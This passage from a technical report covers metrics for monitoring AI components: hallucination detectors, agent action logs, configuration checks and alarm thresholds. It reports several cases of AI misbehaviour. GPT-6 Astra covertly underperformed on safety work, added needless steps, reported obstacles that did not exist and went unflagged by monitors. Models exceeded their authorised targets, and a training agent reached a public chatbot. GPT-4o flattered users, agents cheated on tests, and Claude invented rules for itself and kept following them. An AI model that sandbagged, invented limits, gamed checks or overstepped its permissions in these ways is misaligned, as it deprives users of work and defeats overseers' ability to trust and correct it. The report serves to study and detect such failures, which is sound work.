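Semantic entropy has done less well in newer tests on other models. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 59% to 66%, depending on the model. Perplexity did better on all four models, with 67% to 76%, and it needs only one answer per question. Part of the drop from 79% may come from the set-up, since this test used five samples instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* reports that semantic entropy's calibration error on a larger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, varied from 0.05 to 0.17 across five sets of tasks.

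More fundamentally, semantic entropy detects only errors that vary from sample to sample. If the maintenance assistant learned from an outdated manual, it might answer "20 newton metres" all ten times, and the semantic entropy would be zero. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes that language models readily repeat the same wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher semantic entropy than correct ones, with an AUROC of only 58%.

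Errors can also become consistent across samples as a text grows. If a model invents a university for someone in a biography, its next sentences may describe studies there, and new samples of those sentences will tend to agree because they all start from the same false claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that, in four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. The later claims were also almost four times as numerous. A monitor that flags a first false claim should therefore treat the sentences after it as suspect, even if their scores look normal.

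### Checks against source documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages along with the question. A monitor can compare the answer with the passages, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Software splits the answer into claims, and a model decides whether the passages support each one. If the passages support seven of eight claims, the score is 0.875 and a person can look at the eighth. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes limiting the documents to an approved set, which makes it safer for a system to refuse when it finds no evidence.

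Software can do some checks without a model, such as searching a court judgment for the exact words of a quotation or looking up a reference in a library catalogue. These checks could have exposed the invented quotation and references in the Deloitte report. They would not catch a real reference that does not support the sentence citing it.

A supported claim can still be wrong. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, which the language model presents as current and the technician follows. The answer matches its source, so the monitor would also have to check whether the document is still valid.

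Comparing an answer with its source is especially important for summaries. In the tests by Li, Fang and colleagues, no detector had an AUROC above 70% on summaries of news articles. These detectors relied on repeated samples, probabilities, internal values or the model's own assessment of its answer, and none checked each claim against the article.

### Scoring by a second model

Engineers can also use a language model to score an answer, for example on whether it is correct, polite or within company policy. The scoring model can apply rules that are hard to express as a formula, but it also makes mistakes.

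The simplest version uses the same model to write and score the answer. Li, Fang and colleagues had each model judge whether its own answer was true, and used the probability of the token "False" as the risk score. This had an AUROC of 68% to 77% on question answering, so when a correct answer was compared with a wrong one, the correct answer got the higher risk score about a quarter to a third of the time. Asking the model to state its confidence in words was worse, at 62% to 68%. A separate scoring model may catch errors that the first one misses, but the two can make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

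A factory can measure a scoring model's errors by having people check a sample of answers. Suppose they find 200 false and 200 correct answers, and the scoring model flags 170 of the false ones (85%) and 20 of the correct ones (10%). If it later flags 16% of all answers, the real share of false answers is not 16%. The correction is

false share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

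which gives (0.16 − 0.10) ÷ (0.85 − 0.10), or 8%. This estimate is valid only while both error rates stay the same, so people have to repeat the check when either model or the type of question changes.

Scoring errors also affect research. In *OpenHalDet*, the model GPT-4o-mini labeled answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers. Any labeling mistakes carry over into the AUROC figures for all 16 detectors.

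Scoring every conversation with a large model is expensive. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, in which cheap classifiers select conversations for a reasoning model to examine. Because this selection favors conversations with likely problems, estimating how common those problems are overall still requires a random sample.

### Classifiers on internal activations

The internal values of a language model, also called activations, can reveal errors that its probabilities do not. To use them, engineers collect answers that they know to be correct or wrong and record the activations for each, often averaged over all the tokens in the answer. They then train a small classifier to separate the two groups. In its simplest form, the classifier computes

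risk = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. At run time, this adds very little computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

*The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 77% to 92% for such classifiers on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, compared with 58% for semantic entropy. The table shows results from Li, Fang and colleagues for several kinds of metric. Each range covers the four models unless otherwise noted.

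| Metric | Question answering | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | 62–68% | 51–56% | 50–69% |
| Perplexity | 67–76% | 54–64% | 66–83% |
| Semantic entropy | 59–66% | 52–56% | 60–63% (two models) |
| Model judges its own answer | 68–77% | 59–64% | 60–79% |
| Activation classifier (SAPLMA) | 74–81% | 57–67% | 86–93% |

The classifier was much better at finding wrong tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database search) than at finding errors in summaries. Results varied widely among the methods that use activations. On one of the four models, MIND had an overall AUROC of 75% and CCS only 57%, so access to activations doesn't guarantee a good monitor.

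The classifier would probably perform worse as a monitor in use than it did in the test, because its training and test examples came from the same data sets. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier got worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on another. A factory that trains a classifier on questions about maintenance should therefore test it again before using it for questions about purchasing. The method also requires access to the model's internal values, which a company that rents a closed model usually doesn't have.

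### Metrics on an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command or changing a file, and other software then carries it out and returns the result. This software can log the time, tool, settings, result and cost of every action. The log is useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its work.

Pan and colleagues list several ways in which the loop can fail even if each output looks plausible. The agent may choose the wrong tool, trust outdated notes, skip a check, retry without limit or ask for help too late. It may also do something that nobody authorised. Several metrics can detect such failures:

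- Repeated calls are identical calls with no relevant change between them. Running a test again after editing the code is normal, but running it ten times without an edit suggests that the agent is stuck.
- The failed-call rate is the share of calls that return an error.
- Cost per task can be in tokens, minutes or money.
- Skipped checks are required steps missing from the log. For example, an agent may report that all tests passed when the log contains no test run.
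- Actions outside the task are calls to tools, files or addresses that the task does not permit.

For example, an engineer asks an agent to repair a script that renames the camera station's photographs. The agent makes 60 calls, of which 18 fail and 12 repeat an earlier command exactly. One call raises the station's decision threshold. The 30% failure rate may be harmless, since programmers also run faulty code to read the error message. The threshold change is only one call in 60, but it could let cracked parts through. A single such action should raise an alarm, whereas failed calls are better tracked on a control chart.

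Counts also need a denominator, such as the number of calls. If two versions of an agent each take 12 actions outside their tasks, but the first makes 40,000 calls and the second makes 10,000, the second's rate is four times as high. Pan and colleagues note that records of AI failures seldom include denominators. They also warn that failures in operational records can cluster, so a simple control chart would give too many false alarms.

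To detect actions outside the task, engineers first have to write down what the task permits. Pan and colleagues recommend a procedure like one for a junior operator, which lists permitted tools and targets, prohibited actions, and steps that need a person's approval. Separate software should enforce these rules so that the agent can't waive them. Like the interlock on the compressed-air tank, this software blocks the action instead of reporting it afterwards. A list of permitted tools can't prevent every action outside the task, because an agent can misuse a tool it needs.

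Developers also measure such actions before release. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. However, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The 0% rate therefore applies only to the kinds of task in OpenAI's test.

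OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model that persists at long tasks has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use of such a model, staff found new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used these failures to build new tests.

Monitoring during operation can catch some failures that testing misses, but responding to them takes time. Mint reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

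### User approval and flattery in GPT-4o

User feedback is one of the easiest metrics on generated text to collect. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can compare these ratings between two versions of a model. In April 2025, OpenAI approved a bad update partly because of this kind of metric.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its model GPT-4o on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it aimed to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

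Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on its standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It weighed these few testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update.

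The update had also brought the same kind of feedback into training, by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals that reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the extra signal probably made the problem worse. In general, a signal becomes less useful as a metric once developers train a model to optimise it.

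The approval figures may have accurately measured what users liked in the short term, but they were a poor proxy for whether the answers were honest or good for the user. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company similarly explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

A more direct metric would compare answers to matched questions. For example, a tester could submit the same business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model consistently rates the plan higher when it is presented as the user's, it is probably flattering the user. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its deployment process and block releases over such behaviour, even when user tests look good.

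### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI, used matched tasks to find that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that the model sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety projects, added unnecessary preliminary steps or reported obstacles that did not exist. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes the study's finding that OpenAI's monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment. In most of these sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse work.

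When an agent leaves a difficult task unfinished, it is hard to tell from that task alone whether it withheld effort or lacked the ability, because the logs can look much the same. OpenAI therefore built pairs of programming tasks. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the code in each pair as technically identical. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, making one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

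OpenAI then removed different groups of runs to see what was behind the gap:

| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for explicit decisions to withhold help would therefore have missed most of the gap. Ethical doubt was a much better indicator, but it does not prove that the work was poor. In employees' everyday use, 7.9% of safety-related requests produced expressions of doubt, while only 0.25% produced an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. The doubts in the last row may not have caused the drop, since the tasks that prompted them may have differed in other ways.

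OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about work that resembled something harmful. The gap grew by half when the model was told to be careful. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives absent from its written reasoning. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good answers. In some tests, one grader from that stage scored covertly reduced help higher than either an open refusal or complete work. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader caused the problem.

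By comparing matched tasks, engineers can find a difference that isn't visible in any single log, but not poor work that affects both versions equally. They also need to know which difference to test. In this case, the clue came from researchers whose project had been stuck for days with Astra and moved quickly once they switched to another model.

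## Metrics on metaparameters and configuration

A component's configuration includes the model, metaparameters such as the decision threshold, the prompt, software versions and the chip type. Most of these stay the same for weeks, but monitoring them can still give warning of a failure, because a failure can begin when someone changes a setting or when a setting no longer suits the inputs or the other settings.

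### Unplanned changes

When engineers approve a version of the component, software can record its settings and a hash of each file to compare later with the running configuration. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's entire contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice any change, even to one weight among billions, gives a different one. The software recomputes the hashes whenever the component starts or reloads its settings, and raises an alarm if any differ from the recorded ones.

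A hash of a configuration file doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. If somebody rewrites a threshold of 0.5 as 0.50, the hash changes although the component works exactly as before. Comparing settings value by value is therefore better, and it also identifies the one that changed. Hashes are more useful for large files such as the model itself.

The comparison should use the values the software is running with, because a configuration file may omit some. The software uses defaults for the omitted values, and an update can change those defaults without changing the file. Engineers also need a log of approved changes, or every planned update will set off an alarm.

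Annex 22, a draft European Union rule on medicine manufacturing, would require checks of this kind. According to *Inside the EudraLex Annex 22*, a guide by the consultancy QbD Group, manufacturers would have to keep a model under configuration control and be able to prevent and detect unauthorised changes. Under the draft, the model should also have a confidence threshold below which its output counts as "undecided", so that threshold would need protection too. The European Commission's summary lists both change control and monitoring of the model's performance.

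### A threshold that moves from 0.50 to 0.35

Suppose the camera station's approved threshold is 0.50. A technician tries 0.35 on a test bench, then mistakenly copies the trial configuration to the station. The table sorts one day's 10,000 parts by score.

| Score | Cracked parts | Sound parts | Label at 0.50 | Label at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | 95 | 50 | Defective | Defective |
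| Above 0.35, up to 0.50 | 3 | 250 | Good | Defective |
| Up to 0.35 | 2 | 9,600 | Good | Good |

At 0.50, the station misses 5 cracked parts and rejects 50 sound ones. At 0.35, it misses only 2 but rejects 300 sound ones, so total rejects rise from 145 to 398.

Metrics on the photographs and on the model's scores and hidden values would not change, because the software applies the threshold after the model has finished. If the line runs all day, it normally produces about 6 rejects an hour, and a control chart of rejects would have an upper three-sigma limit of about 13. The new rate is about 17, so the chart would probably signal within an hour or two, but the supervisor might suspect a bad batch from the foundry. The configuration comparison would raise an alarm before the first part arrived and would identify the setting and its old and new values.

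The comparison fails if the station doesn't use the value in its file, for example because a programmer wrote a different threshold directly into the code. Engineers can test the threshold the station actually uses with two stored photographs whose scores are 0.48 and 0.52. The station should label the first part "good" and the second "defective". If it labels both "defective", the threshold is below 0.48.

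None of these checks proves that 0.35 is worse. The 0.35 setting prevents 3 missed cracks a day but causes 250 more false rejects, so it would be cheaper overall if a missed crack costs more than about 83 times as much as a false reject. An alarm about a changed setting is a reason to restore the approved value and find out who changed it. Adopting the new value is a separate decision that requires a test.

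### Validated ranges

Some changes are less worrying because the new value falls within a range engineers have already tested. Suppose they tried the station at thresholds of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on parts of known condition and found all three acceptable. Software could then log a change to 0.45 but raise an alarm for a change to 0.35.

Nobody tested a threshold of 0.45, but its results on the same parts must lie between those at 0.40 and 0.50, because raising the threshold can never reduce the number of missed cracks or increase the number of false rejects. Many other settings don't have such a predictable effect, so a component that works at two values of one of these settings may fail at a value between them.

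A validated range also applies to only one version of the model. After retraining, cracked parts might get lower scores, and a threshold of 0.50 would then miss more of them. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim of reliability needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. Whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the team should record the change and retest whatever it affects. Software can enforce this by storing the range with the model's hash and treating the range as expired when the hash changes.

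Ranges can also apply to values that change as people use a component. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and OpenAI's Codex team, reports on complaints that the coding agent Codex had got worse. When a conversation nearly fills the amount of text the model can process at once, Codex has the model summarise it and starts again from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance declined as the number of these summaries in a session grew, and a rising share of sessions used them. OpenAI improved the summaries and added a warning that encourages users to keep conversations focused. Software can count the summaries without knowing the correct answers, and can show the count to the user during the session.

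### Settings that interact

Two settings can each be within their tested range and still fail together. For example, suppose engineers add temperature scaling to the camera station. With two labels, the score for "defective" is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z ÷ T))

where z is the difference between the two logits and T is the temperature. A cracked part with z = 1.39 has a score of 0.80 at a temperature of 1 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2.

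| | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 (score 0.80) | Rejects the part | Rejects the part |
| Temperature 2 (score 0.67) | Rejects the part | Passes the part |

If the approved values are a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.50, a team that changes one setting at a time will see the station reject this part in every test, because the station accepts it only when both changes are made together.

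Testing every combination of settings becomes impossible as the number of settings grows. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn pieces of software on or off, and was removing 80 more. Sixty switches have 2⁶⁰ combinations, or more than a billion billion. Ten well-chosen test runs can cover every combination of values for every pair of switches, but some faults occur only when three or more switches have particular values. Removing switches, as OpenAI did, reduces the number of combinations that can go wrong.

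Some settings are safe only for certain inputs. A long camera exposure may suit dull rubber parts but make polished metal so bright that cracks can't be seen in the image. The exposure time and the photographs of each material might all be within their own limits, so the rule has to check the exposure time against the type of part on the conveyor.

### Components that keep learning

These checks are simplest for a model that stays fixed after approval. Some components keep learning from new data, so their hash changes with every update. For these components, engineers can chart the settings and signals of the training process.

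In the basic method, each update changes every weight as follows:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The loss measures how badly the predictions fit the labels, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a weight. Engineers often plan for the learning rate to fall over time, so a useful metric is the difference between the actual and planned learning rates at each step.

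A learning rate that is too high can make each update overshoot. Suppose a model has one weight w and a loss of w², so the gradient is 2w. Starting from w = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.64, and the loss falls to 0.41 after two updates. A learning rate of 1.1 gives weights of −1.2 and 1.44, and the loss rises to 2.07. A chart of the second run would show the loss rising steadily.

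Loss and gradient size can also reveal bad data. A common loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the training label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the loss is 0.05. If a software error swaps the labels "good" and "defective", the loss for the same part becomes 3.0, and the gradient with respect to the logit becomes 19 times as large. Software that checks these values before it applies an update can reject the batch. But when only 1% of the labels are wrong, the average loss rises from about 0.05 to 0.08, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

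A falling loss doesn't prove that the component is improving. If the factory labels as sound every part that the model passed, the labels repeat the model's mistakes, and the loss can fall while the model learns to pass more cracked parts. Engineers therefore need to test each update on stored photographs of parts whose condition they know, and keep the previous version in case the test fails. Pan and colleagues similarly treat each lasting update that a system makes to itself as a repair with its own version number, which engineers must test and monitor. The log for each version can also include the privacy budget, a limit on how much training may reveal about individuals.

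Regulators may prefer to avoid the problem. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that, under the draft rule, manufacturers should not use adaptive models or language models in critical steps of making medicines. After a 2025 consultation, the European Medicines Agency began to reassess this position and planned a workshop for June and July 2026 on possible safeguards.

### Three serving faults in Claude

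*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run Claude models caused some users to get worse answers in August and early September 2025.

| Fault | Start | What went wrong | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
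| Corrupted output | 25 August | A misconfiguration sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | No figure given |
| Token selection | 25–26 August | New code exposed a compiler fault that could drop the most probable token | No figure given |

The routing fault became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later. About 30% of users of the coding agent Claude Code during this period had at least one request go to the wrong type of server. Later messages from the same user usually went to the same server, so some users got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so an average over all platforms would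 have understated the problem.

Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the decline. The company attributes this to noisy tests and to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had noticed problems, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

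A noisy test can miss such a fault. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right server and 60% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the average falls to 89.8%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so nobody would notice this drop. If 16% of requests go there, the average falls to 85.2%, a clear drop. Counting short requests on long-text servers could have revealed the fault at 0.8% without scoring any answers, but engineers would have needed to think of that check in advance. Comparing each server's settings with the approved ones would probably not have helped, because the servers may have been correctly set up for long texts.

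The token-selection fault shows how settings can interact. On Google's TPU chips, a compiler option that was on by default allowed some steps to calculate token probabilities with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers. The steps could therefore give different results for which token was most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025, engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary.

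The workaround had also hidden a second fault, in a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens. The search sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes (numbers of inputs processed together) and model configurations. The results also depended on which operations ran before or after the search and on whether debugging tools were on. Passing tests at batch sizes of 8 and 64 therefore would not show that the search worked at 32. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one.

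An alarm for unauthorised changes would have missed the token-selection fault, because engineers removed the workaround on purpose. A log of approved changes can still help after complaints begin, since engineers can compare the dates of the changes and the complaints, and test the most recent changes first. Anthropic added a pre-deployment test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

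### Later investigations

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another month of complaints, this time mainly about Claude Code, to three more changes, all of which Anthropic had made deliberately.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons, from high to medium to shorten delays. Medium effort had given only slightly worse results in Anthropic's tests, but the tests underestimated how much the loss of quality mattered to users. Users noticed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. A customer who relied on the default would have found no change in their own settings.

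On 26 March, Anthropic released code that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier changes. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

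The third change was a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets with every request. The line limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had found no loss of quality, but in combination with other prompt changes the line made Claude's code worse. Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop. The company withdrew the line on 20 April, four days after its release, and promised to run a broad set of tests on every future change to the system prompt.

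OpenAI investigated Codex and found several small problems but no single large one. Tests on each type of hardware gave slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. An error in how the software restricted the choice of tokens made some answers switch language mid-sentence, but it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found two extra newlines around the description of the available tools, which further analysis showed to be harmless. Because an exact comparison can detect harmless changes too, engineers also need a quality test to find out which differences matter.

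Configuration errors that slow responses are easier to notice than those that only make answers slightly worse, because any chart of response times would show the slowdown. OpenAI traced one period of slow responses in Codex to a configuration error.

### Gaps in the evidence

These cases show that configuration faults can degrade a widely used component for weeks. They are not enough to judge how well configuration metrics detect such faults, because none of the companies reports what share of faults its checks caught or how many false alarms they raised. The companies also describe only faults they eventually found.

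Few studies monitor metaparameters or configuration. Among the 136 studies in the 2025 review by Naveed and colleagues, 19 used the KS statistic to detect data drift and 28 used accuracy to monitor performance. Only three tracked a version number, and one tracked how often engineers returned to an earlier model. The review lists no study that monitored a decision threshold, learning rate or gradient size, and only five that monitored reinforcement learning. It excluded studies of language models, so it may have missed some relevant work. Configuration checks may also attract little research because comparing two values seems too simple to study. There is little data on harder questions, such as which combinations to test.

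Configuration metrics miss any failure that begins outside the recorded settings. For example, every hash and threshold stays the same when the lamp ages or the factory tightens its quality standard. The metrics also miss a value that was already wrong when engineers approved it.

A company that rents a model also has to deal with the provider's control over many of the settings. Infobae's news report *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo"* (2026) describes restrictions that Anthropic placed on Claude after the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026. For some questions about research on language models, the restrictions could alter Claude's answers without the user's knowledge. A customer who checked only their own prompt and settings would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic wanted to stop competitors from using Claude to develop rival models. It withdrew the restrictions after two days, admitted that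 hiding them had been a mistake and replaced them with a mechanism that notifies the user.

Providers' incident notices may not fill this gap in time. OpenAI's first notice of an incident with its model 6.1 Sol on 27 October 2026, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), named three affected services but no cause. Customers can instead send the model the same test questions every day and chart the scores. This can reveal a hidden change only if the questions cover the affected subject, and it won't identify the setting responsible.

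Long tasks can also create instructions that no configuration file contains. Infobae reports that Claude sometimes writes extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. For now, Anthropic advises asking Claude to review these rules and delete the ones it no longer needs. To detect the problem automatically, software would have to search the conversation for such rules.

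## From a metric to a warning: thresholds, false alarms and response

A configuration check needs no threshold, because any unapproved change is a reason to investigate. Most other metrics vary in normal operation, so engineers have to choose the value at which software raises an alarm and decide what should happen after an alarm.

### Setting a threshold

Engineers usually set a threshold using runs that went well, because these are plentiful, while failures are rare and differ from one another. Suppose a monitor computes a risk score for 1,000 photographs that the camera station labelled correctly. If engineers place the threshold just above the 950th score in ascending order, the monitor flags 50 of the 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Engineers need no examples of failure to set the threshold this way, but they don't learn how many failures the monitor will catch.

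With few successful runs, the false-alarm rate remains uncertain. To be 95% confident that a monitor's rate is below 10%, engineers need 29 successful runs without a false alarm, because a monitor with a 10% rate would have less than a 5% chance of raising none (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). They need 59 such runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for 1%. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, had only five calibration runs from its real-world tests. These were too few to set a threshold for a 10% limit, so the study reports no false-alarm rate for those tests.

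Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (*CURA*, 2026) set a warning threshold for an agent that operates desktop software by looking at screenshots. They began with a threshold so high that it almost never triggered a warning, then lowered it in steps. At each step, a statistical test checked whether the false-alarm rate on a separate set of successful runs was convincingly below a chosen limit. They kept the last threshold that passed. When they repeated the procedure 200 times with different splits of the data and a limit of 10%, the false-alarm rate on unseen runs exceeded the limit in 4.5% of the repetitions, compared with the roughly 5% that the method allows.

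A monitor that checks an agent or robot at every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in one run. Engineers therefore set the threshold for whole runs, for example by using the highest score in each successful run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a threshold that limits the chance of even one false alarm during a run. The normal score can also change within a run. For example, a robot's score may rise whenever it grasps something. *ReAP* (2026) therefore uses thresholds that vary over the run.

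A threshold may not suit new conditions. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor to an agent with a stronger planning model, the false-alarm rate tripled. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tuned a robot monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% but measured an average of 26.5% on held-out data.

One remedy is to keep updating the threshold during operation, but only after successful runs. In one test in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, this rule flagged 94.1% of failing runs, with false alarms on 8.2% of successful ones. Updating after every run reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29.4% of failing runs because the threshold had adapted to the failures. The success-only rule requires someone to check which runs succeeded. It also did worse when several conditions changed together, with false-alarm rates of 19% to 37%.

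### Combining metrics

A system with several monitors can raise an alarm when any of them does, or only when all of them do. Suppose two monitors independently catch 60% of failures each and wrongly flag 5% of sound runs each. If the system raises an alarm when either monitor does, it catches 84% of failures and flags 9.75% of sound runs. If it requires both, it catches 36% and flags 0.25%. Real monitors often react to the same runs, so combining them usually changes the rates of a single monitor by less than this.

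Kumar and colleagues instead add six signals together, including the length of the agent's output, phrases in its written reasoning such as "going in circles", and the difference between the next screenshot and a prediction of it. They first express each signal as a number of standard deviations from normal, then feed the total into a CUSUM chart, so that a long series of slightly unusual steps can trigger an alarm.

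Adding more signals can make a monitor worse. When Kumar and colleagues scored runs after they had ended, a combination of eight signals had an AUROC of 82.8%, while fourteen signals had 81.1%. The number of tokens alone had 80.2%, because failed runs tend to be long. The difference between the token count and the eight signals was not statistically significant. The combination helped more while the agent was still working. With a false-alarm limit of 20%, it caught 56% of failures, compared with 38% for a running total of tokens.

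### Earlier alarms or fewer false ones

The next table shows the share of failures that Kumar and colleagues' monitor caught as they allowed more false alarms. On runs they had not used to set the threshold, that share was three to five percentage points lower than in the table.

| Limit on false alarms | Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
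| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

Lowering the threshold can never delay the alarm in a given run. The median warning in the table still gets shorter at the lower threshold because each row covers a different set of failures. The lower threshold also catches runs whose score rises slowly, and the alarm comes late in those runs.

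Requiring several warnings in a row before raising an alarm also reduces false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of photographs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags three given photographs in a row is 1 in 8,000. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring photographs share the same lighting. The rule delays the alarm by two photographs, which hardly matters for an ageing lamp, but it cannot catch a fault that appears in only one photograph, such as a single cracked part.

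### Base rates

The share of alarms that are true depends on how common failures are, as well as on the monitor. If p is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures that the monitor catches and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of true alarms = c × p ÷ (c × p + f × (1 − p))

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound runs. The table applies it to 10,000 runs at each of two failure rates, taken from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The article covers the Frontier Hazard Tracker, in which the AI safety company Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios to test whether agents exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. These are rates in tests for cheating, not in ordinary use.

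| | 0.8% of runs fail | 62.8% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 6,280 |
| Failures flagged | 72 | 5,652 |
| Sound runs flagged | 496 | 186 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 97% |
| Share of unflagged runs that failed | 0.08% | 15% |

With the better model, seven in eight alarms are false, even though the detector is the same. The detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.7% for half the alarms to be true. With the worse model, almost every alarm is true, but a run without an alarm still has a 15% chance of being a failure.

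If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking the better model's 568 alarms takes 47 hours and exposes 72 failures. That may be worthwhile if a failure is expensive. Checking the worse model's 5,838 alarms would take 487 hours, and it would make more sense to stop using that model for this work.

A low failure rate can still produce many failures. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the cheating rate should be very close to 0%, because agents get many chances to cheat each day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

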